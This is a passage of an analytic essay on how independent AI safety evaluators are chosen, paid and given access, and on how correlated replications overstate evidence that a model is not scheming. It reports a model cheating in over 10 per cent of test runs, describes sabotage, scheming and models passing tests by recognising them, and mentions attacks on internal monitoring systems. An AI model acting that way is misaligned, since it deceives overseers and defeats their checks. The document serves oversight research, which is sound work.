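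Back-checks would also work for crisp claims. If someone has kept a sealed copy of the model, a second team can repeat a random sample of an evaluator's measurements, and any large discrepancy needs an explanation. They would work less well for a fuzzy claim, such as that a model poses very little risk. Two honest teams could disagree about that, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had been lenient.

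Random assignment needs a large enough pool of qualified verifiers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and fewer will be able to assess any particular risk. If only three can do so and two have ties to the developer, only one is eligible and the assignment cannot be random.

AI developers also have more control than factories over what a verifier can see. A developer can give an unwelcome evaluator fewer days, older models or slower answers, while a plant manager can't easily hide a chimney from an auditor standing next to it. Random assignment of evaluators would therefore also need fixed terms of access. In Gujarat, a regulator received the auditors' reports and could act on them, whereas AI developers in the United States mostly receive evaluators' findings themselves and decide what to do about them.

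### METR's two reviews of one safety report

In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as secretly doing poor work on safety research or leaving hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

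METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* has two versions, one for Anthropic's draft of 11 February and one for its revision of 3 March. METR saw the whole report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's evidence about the model itself came from Anthropic's documents, other researchers' articles and METR's own earlier tests.

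METR agreed with the overall conclusion both times but found parts of the argument weak. It rated Anthropic's four general claims as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | First review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agrees, with significant issues | Agrees |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Agrees |
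| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain, with significant issues | Uncertain, with significant issues |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees, with significant issues | Agrees, with significant issues |

METR doubted the claim about hiding because Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise. METR also knew of misbehaviour the tests had not caught. On one set of METR's own software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. METR said it was more confident in its overall agreement because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it won't be available for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

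METR's other main objection concerned the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was unsure how much the follow-up had influenced them. They may have misread the question, but an employer that questions only the people whose answers it dislikes will tend to bias the results in its favor.

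After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered mainly reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a source of bad goals, though earlier stages of training could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities sabotage would require. The criticisms of the survey and of the claim about hiding remained. The review therefore seems to have improved the report without softening METR's main doubts, and readers can check this because METR published both versions.

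The arrangement gave METR financial independence, at least from direct payment, but much less managerial independence. Anthropic chose the reviewer, supplied most of the evidence and could veto publication. A veto matters even if the company never uses it. If companies suppress some critical reviews, the published ones will be too favourable overall, even if each is honest. Anthropic let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic's check before publication led METR to reword one minor issue, and METR said the change did not affect its conclusions.

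### Claude's share of the research, as rated by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research its own models do. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic noted that it made the ratings with its own models. There seems to be no outside measurement to compare them with.

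The company decided what counts as leading, supplied the records and had Claude judge Claude's contribution. Even a fairly good rater could be off by several percentage points. If Claude led 20 per cent of the work, a rater that recognised 90 per cent of those cases but wrongly added 10 per cent of the others would report 26 per cent (18 plus 8).

The increase is harder to attribute to rater error. If the same rater produced the February figure, it can't have been wrongly labelling 10 per cent of the other cases as led by Claude then, because it gave that label to less than 1 per cent of all work. But its error rate could have risen since, because there may have been few borderline cases in February and many by August.

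Anthropic's interests could push the figure either way. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's call for slower development, but it may also attract regulation. An outside team with access to the records could check the figure without settling the question of motive. It could draw 300 pieces of work at random and have people classify them without seeing Claude's ratings. If they also found 26 per cent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

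### Evaluators inside the companies

Such a check needs someone who can search the company's records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. (IEEE 1012 uses the word differently. There, embedded verification is work by the developer's own staff beside the programmers, and it has the least independence of any form in the standard.)

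The first agreements vary a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those OpenAI announced in November.

| Evaluator | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
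| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviews a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people test for four months whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Examines the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
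| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitors and debugs training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved a lot since the spring, when the company could have blocked its review. METR can also publicly dispute a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal what the company removed. OpenAI's terms are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run there, less than it had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Thezvi considered the projects worthwhile but well short of Altman's promise,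 and noted that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The agreements deal mostly with access, and no company has to delay a model because an evaluator objects.

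### What refusing payment does and doesn't remove

METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so in terms of the earlier calculation, a critical report cost METR no fees.

But METR does receive other things of value from AI companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

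Access can influence an evaluator much as fees do, because a company can withhold it next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, can't address this. He also objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a company's co-founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of one of the company's investors. While his organisation is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there.

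*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among evaluators, their donors and AI companies. The essay shows many ways bias could enter evaluations, but not that any particular verdict was wrong. In Gujarat, the researchers measured the same chimneys again, which let them establish that auditors were lying. No one has done the equivalent for AI evaluators, so it is not known whether these ties change what they report.

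Disclosure at least reveals some of the pressure on verifiers. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and that it received four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio's evaluation could easily have missed something, even if SecureBio did not favour OpenAI.

Other evaluators have commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Accenture is too large to depend much on one client, but the people who run the part that promotes those tools might. thezvi mentions a report that OpenAI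 had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a financial reason to please that company, whoever pays for the evaluation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on what they are told by employees, whose jobs depend on the developer. In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

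OpenAI disputed this account, saying it remained committed to outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and later objected that the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone for sharing secrets, even if the recipient is a safety researcher. But if other employees can't tell what the rules allow, even a justified dismissal can discourage them from talking to evaluators.

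The terms for Apollo Research give OpenAI some control over whom Apollo's assessors interview and what Apollo publishes. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may interview, though it says they can ask to speak to more. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with an embarrassing fact to report would have to do it with the company's knowledge. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

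In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would help, especially if the contract also forbade retaliation. Evaluators could check what staff say against logs and code, so that a mistaken or resentful employee would not determine the findings.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Among other things, it encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The companies choose their own evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord.

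The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test AI systems. The governor of California has signed two related laws, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Illinois law will require audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but, according to NPR, does not require it.

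Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft parts of the FRONTIER Act, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start to approve whatever they see. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that requiring audits and licensing auditors is not enough to prevent this. Under the old system there, the law required audits and the regulator approved the auditors, yet the auditors reported only about an eighth of the true share of violations. A law that lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, even from a licensed list, would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

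### Knowing too little or standing too close

Developers can object that outsiders don't know enough to judge their work. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. An employee with two years' experience of the systems would have known where to look.

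METR's reviews of the sabotage report also show that inside information can change a reviewer's judgment. METR became less concerned about one part of Anthropic's training after the company privately explained how it had checked for bad incentives. But Anthropic also disclosed problems with one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others. Outsiders who had seen only the public report would have worried too much about the training and too little about the experiments.

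The people with the most relevant knowledge often have the closest ties to AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Excluding everyone who had ever worked with an AI company would leave few people able to read a company's training code.

Evaluators who spend long enough inside a company may begin to think like its staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (in French) reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Capture is a concern even with bank examiners. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office again criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation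 for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Yet those examiners work for a public agency that a bank can't dismiss, while the evaluators at Anthropic are there because the company invited them.

An evaluator loses knowledge when it rotates staff, but it can limit the loss by staggering the rotation. If a team of six replaces two people each year, each person stays for three years, and four of the six always have at least a year's experience. Short visits are much less efficient, because someone who needs a month to learn a company's systems spends a quarter of a four-month engagement doing so.

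Outsiders can be useful without knowing as much as an employee. METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Employees of METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and also found new vulnerabilities. Both projects had a clear target and results that the company could confirm. Broad judgements about risk probably need more time and deeper access.

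I think an evaluator's lack of knowledge is easier to fix than its reluctance to publish what it finds. A developer can give an outsider more time, better records and private conversations with staff, but more access doesn't help much if the evaluator is reluctant to publish. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure a chimney's emissions and still misreported them. So the embedded team can include people with industry experience, provided that someone other than the developer appoints and pays them. A separate team with fewer ties can then re-check a random sample of their measurements, which takes much less inside knowledge than deciding what to measure.

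## Independent replication and the adding up of evidence

A second team that re-checks an evaluator's measurements is attempting a replication. Its agreement is stronger evidence if it shares less with the first team, and teams with different employers can still share tools and data. If both run the same grader on the same transcripts, they will get the same number, however bad the grader is.

### What each kind of replication leaves shared

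"Replication" can refer to several different exercises. The table orders them by how much of the original work each reuses and applies each to the agent whose grader counts refusals as honest.

| Kind | What it keeps | What it can expose | In the deception example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | The code and the data | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Prints 20 per cent again |
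| Rewriting the code from the description | The data and the written method | Bugs, and steps that the description leaves out | Gives a new figure only if the new programmer treats refusals differently |
| Collecting new data | The written method | Luck, and methods that fit only the old questions | Gives about 20 per cent, because the model refuses new questions too |
| Using a different method | Only the question | A bad measure | People who talk to the model for an hour notice that it refuses half of what they ask |

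Re-running a program with a different random seed, the number that fixes its chance steps, can also expose a lucky result. In another variant, outsiders get the original data and choose their own analysis. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large study discussed below, counts a test as a replication only if its evidence is independent of the original, which means either newly collected data or existing data that the original study hadn't used.

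Failures become harder to interpret further down the table. If a re-run gives a different number, somebody misreported the original number or left out a file. If an hour of conversation gives a different impression of the model, the original claim may be wrong, or the conversations may have measured something else. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) makes the same point about psychology, where a failed test by a different method has few clear implications for the original study. It therefore makes sense to start with the easy re-run, since there is little point in collecting new data to test a number that nobody can regenerate.

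### How much one more success is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a successful replication, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of success if the claim is true / chance of success if it is false)

Suppose a claim initially has a 20 per cent probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A replication has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false, so each success multiplies the odds by four. After one success the odds are 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. After two they are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and after three they are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

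We can multiply like this only if the replications are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, we can learn nothing more about one result from the others. Suppose instead that three teams share a grader and must all succeed or all fail. The first success raises the probability that the claim is true to 50 per cent. We then know that the other two teams will also report success, so their results leave the probability at 50 per cent.

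Most real replications fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the replications share something that makes them succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. Three successes then raise the probability that the claim is true to 83 per cent instead of 94, but ten successes out of ten raise it only to 69 per cent. A true claim would pass ten independent replications only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so a perfect record suggests that the ten shared something that made them all succeed, and should count as one. Eight successes and two failures would be far better evidence, because replications that must succeed or fail together can't produce a mixed result.

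Sharing weakens a replication by raising the chance that it succeeds even though the claim is false. If using the agent's own grader raises this chance from 0.2 to 0.6, one success raises the probability of the claim only from 20 to 25 per cent. The chance also depends on how the claim might be false. Successfully re-running the agent's code is strong evidence that a number was not invented, but almost no evidence about refusals.

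### A hundred psychology studies

The best-known test of published findings with new data is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which the 270 researchers of the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Each team chose a study that matched its expertise, usually repeated the last experiment in the paper, and used the original materials when it could get them. The teams showed their plans to the original authors and registered them publicly before collecting data. Afterwards, an analyst from outside each team repeated its analysis.

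Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Small samples don't explain this, because the replications had an average power of 92 per cent, meaning a 92 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study reported. Kunert (2016) calculates in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* that about 89 of the 97 positive findings should have replicated, but 35 did.

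Some of the 64 per cent of findings that failed to replicate may still be true. An effect may be real but smaller than first reported, and a replication can fail by chance or because conditions differ. The replication teams themselves judged that 39 per cent of the effects had replicated. When the collaboration pooled the original and new data, 68 per cent of the effects were significant. But pooling counts the original result towards its own replication, including any luck that helped to get it published.

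*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated the exercise more widely, with 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, by the usual test of a significant result in the same direction. On twelve other measures, the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent, and the highest figure again came from pooling the original and new evidence. Replications that used existing but previously unused data succeeded about as often as those that collected new data. That could be useful for checking automated researchers, because an unused dataset is often much cheaper than a new experiment.

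Both projects mostly chose positive results to replicate, which makes some decline inevitable. Luck made some of those results larger, and it doesn't carry over to the replication, as with the best of 150 methods.

### When the original authors repeat their own work

Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the complete publication history of 100 psychology journals and examined 500 articles that used the word "replication". Most of the replications succeeded, which seems to contradict the Open Science Collaboration's results. But replications were significantly less likely to succeed if they shared no author with the original study.

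Makel and Plucker later found the same pattern in education research. The American Educational Research Association's press release *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014) gives the figures.

| Who replicated the study | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The original authors, in the same publication | 88.7% |
| A team with at least one original author, in a new publication | 70.6% |
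| A completely new team | 54% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is nearly 35 percentage points. The original authors may interpret unclear data in favour of their earlier finding, or their replication may share unnoticed conditions with the first study, such as a laboratory or a badly calibrated instrument. Selective publication could also produce much of the difference, since a paper whose second experiment contradicts its first is harder to publish, and authors can leave the second experiment out.

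The sample may not be typical either. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports that database searches for the word "replication" miss more than 80 per cent of the articles whose authors say they are replicating earlier work.

Defenders of the original findings reasonably reply that the original authors succeed more often because they are better at running the experiment. Protzko and Schooler (2020) tested a version of this in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*. Across 100 attempts to replicate five well-known studies, they found no relationship between the result and the replicating researcher's h-index, a measure of how many often-cited papers somebody has written. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, too, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the teams' experience and expertise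 did.

Neither result fully answers the reply. The evidence counts against general skill as the explanation, but much less against know-how specific to one experiment. An obscure psychologist who has spent two years on an experiment may know exactly how to keep the participants from guessing its purpose, while a famous one may not know how to run it.

Kunert tested whether findings that authors had repeated within the original paper did better when outsiders tested them, as they should if authors' repetitions of their own findings are good evidence. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, they did not. *Replication, a Hallmark of Good Science* (Grant, Snook and Button, 2025), however, describes a computer simulation of research in which replications were most likely to succeed when the original author had already repeated the finding once. Self-replication can therefore be informative in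 principle, but the published record in psychology may be less informative because authors can choose which of their repetitions to publish.

Outsiders can be biased as well. Laws quotes the psychologist David Bakan, who warned almost 50 years earlier that a replicator should watch for a motive to prove the first investigator wrong. The Open Science Collaboration's procedure partly addresses this bias. The original authors could criticise the plan, so their know-how went into the experiment, but they didn't collect the new data. An automated researcher could help replicate its own work in the same way, by reviewing the plan without running the code.

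### Many analysts and one dataset

A finding can also depend on who analyses the data, even when the data stay the same. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) summarises the main experiments with human analysts. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer dataset, and the teams disagreed about the size of the effect and whether it was significant. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test one hypothesis about social policy, and the teams disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

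Disagreement is less common with ordinary published claims. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the original data for each. Of the reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite.

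Copies of a single AI model can disagree when they analyze the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund, and they disagreed about as much as human teams had. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that repeated runs with identical settings could produce different analyses, though it tested only one task on one dataset. An agent's analysis is therefore one of many it could have produced.

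This is encouraging, because a second run can reveal that a conclusion depends on a choice somebody made in the analysis. But variety in the results doesn't show that the errors are independent. The 150 agents could have disagreed about how to remove unusual trades while all relying on a price column that contained a mistake. More reanalyses wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every analyst, human or AI, started from the same file.

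### Agents that replicate papers

Replication by people is slow. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers, and replicating 100 psychology studies took more than five years. Agents could do much more if the original researchers provide enough material.

Most of the AI research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed came with code, but fewer than half came with random seeds or execution traces (records of what the system did at each step). The survey did not test whether the published code still runs. I suspect traces matter more than seeds for agents built on language models, because running an agent again with the same settings can give different results, while a trace at least shows what happened the first time.

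Several groups have measured how well agents replicate human papers, and what their scores mean depends on who wrote the grading criteria. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's researchers and the papers' authors wrote the rubrics together, dividing the work into 8,316 tasks, and a language model graded each task separately. The best agent in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent, but that model is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current agents. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version of the benchmark, which grades the code without running it or checking the results.

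*ReplicationBench* (2025) also uses tasks written with the original authors, here in astrophysics. It grades faithfulness to the paper's methods separately from the correctness of the results. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has a harder kind of task, based on 39 claims from social and behavioural science. It doesn't supply the new data, so the agent has to obtain independent evidence itself, as a human replicator would.

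By August 2026, the grading criteria could also be generated automatically. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small agent called Faraday on rewards from a judge that used such criteria. Faraday then beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. Falck and colleagues report that the judge agrees with human assessments of replication quality, which matters because the same team built the tasks, the judge and the agent. Unlike the other two models, Faraday had also been trained with this judge. Having people grade a new set of tasks would show how much of Faraday's lead comes from learning what the judge rewards.

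A rubric from the original authors is independent of the agent, but not of the paper. Suppose the deception study's rubric said "count refusals as honest". An agent that repeated this mistake would get full marks, and one that corrected it might lose some. These benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent can do what a paper describes. We can learn whether the paper is right only if the agent is free to report that the claim failed, and someone rewards it for doing so when the failure is real.

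### Ten correct studies and one shared assumption

Replications of a single claim and separate studies of a larger question raise the same problem, because somebody has to add them up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is where automated safety research could go badly wrong. Their argument concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and it has roughly these premises:

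1. A company that automates alignment research wants an overall safety assessment, which is a well-calibrated probability that its next model isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. No experiment can measure this directly, since nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. The assessment therefore has to combine many indirect studies, such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internal activity.
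3. The conclusions of these studies are uncertain, and the uncertainties are correlated. The agents that do the research share weights, data and training, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions.
4. Some of these correlations are unknown or hard to model, so whoever combines the studies may treat them as more independent than they are.
5. The company can't rely on later experience to correct the assessment, because it may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

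They conclude that the assessment could be seriously overconfident even if every study in it states its own uncertainty accurately. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do.

The effect can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a model is scheming. Each study finds nothing suspicious with probability 0.9 if the model is not scheming and 0.45 if it is, so each clean result halves the odds of scheming. Ten independent clean results reduce the odds from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a probability of about 0.02 per cent.

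Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell it is being tested, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model behaves well in the tests and passes them as often as an innocent one. The probability of scheming after ten clean results is then about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times the earlier figure. A thousand more studies with the same assumption could not bring it below 2.4 per cent.

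Checking the studies in pairs doesn't always reveal such a dependence. Suppose either exactly one of three studies is wrong or all three are, with each of the four possibilities equally likely. Each study is then wrong half the time, and any two look independent because both are wrong a quarter of the time. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time too, twice as often as independent studies would be.

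Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the company would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. In the example, such a diagram would connect all ten studies to the assumption about tests, and the 2.5 per cent figure would follow from that connection. However, this method accounts only for assumptions that somebody thinks to include in the diagram.

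The fourth premise seems to me the least certain. Bowkis and colleagues support it with reasoning and examples, but don't measure how far real assessments overcount their evidence. People who know that a thousand studies came from the same model may give them little weight, which would lead to wasted effort more than false confidence. But discounting every study equally isn't a solution, because it also discounts the few that are independent.

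### Whether human research is any better

Human researchers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) recounts a more recent example from the social sciences. Given the same data, researchers who opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces public support for the welfare state, and those who favoured it tended to find the opposite. If a group of researchers had all held the same view of immigration, their assessment would have looked well supported.

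Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse for AI because shared weights and training add correlations that human teams don't have, and because correlations are harder to find in a large body of research. They also expect training on human approval to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The evidence on whether shared weights and training add correlations is mixed. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, but the 150 agents with the trading data disagreed about as much as people do. I know of no study that compares how far human and automated safety research depend on shared assumptions.

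The argument holds even if AI is no worse than people, as long as the correlations exist and the people adding up the evidence underestimate them. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without hurting anyone, and experiments eventually corrected them, but a company that is wrong about a scheming model may not have that long to discover its mistake.

A human group might produce ten studies that share an assumption, and a reader could check all ten and perhaps notice it. AI agents could produce a thousand such studies. These would look far more convincing than the ten, but by the arithmetic above they would provide almost exactly the same amount of evidence.

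### Varying the replications on purpose

The more promising reply is that AI replications are cheap enough for a company to vary them deliberately. It can run ten agents with different models, instructions and methods more easily than it can hire ten laboratories with different training and opposing beliefs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

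In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, partly because they explored different kinds of analysis. The questions came from political science, public health, psychology and biology. If agents that start out believing a claim is false still find that it holds, this is better evidence than agreement among neutral copies of the same agent.

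In the example with ten studies, adding one study that doesn't depend on the shared assumption cuts the remaining risk from about 2.5 to 1.2 per cent, while adding ten that do depend on it leaves the risk almost unchanged. The extra study might use evidence from ordinary use of the model, where there are fewer signs of a test. METR reasoned this way when it was partly reassured by the weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use.

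Deliberate variation is seriously limited because somebody has to know what to vary. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) let agents running on four models choose freely how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to fit. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and others sorted agents' decisions from an experiment of this kind using a fixed list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit any of them. In at least one case, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. A company that varied everything on such a list would still leave that decision to chance.

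When variations are easy to run, it is also easier to choose a convenient answer. In the same experiment, the choice of model and persona shifted the conclusions even among methodologically sound analyses, and 86 per cent of the reports passed an independent AI review. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore run a hundred agents and publish only one respectable report that reached it. To prevent this, the company has to fix the set of variations in advance and report every run.

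It would help to list the assumptions that a body of research depends on and, for each one, commission at least one study that doesn't rely on it. An agent can draft much of the list and run most of the studies. Outsiders, preferably from other fields, should add to the list, because nobody inside the project will write down an assumption that every agent and reviewer takes for granted.
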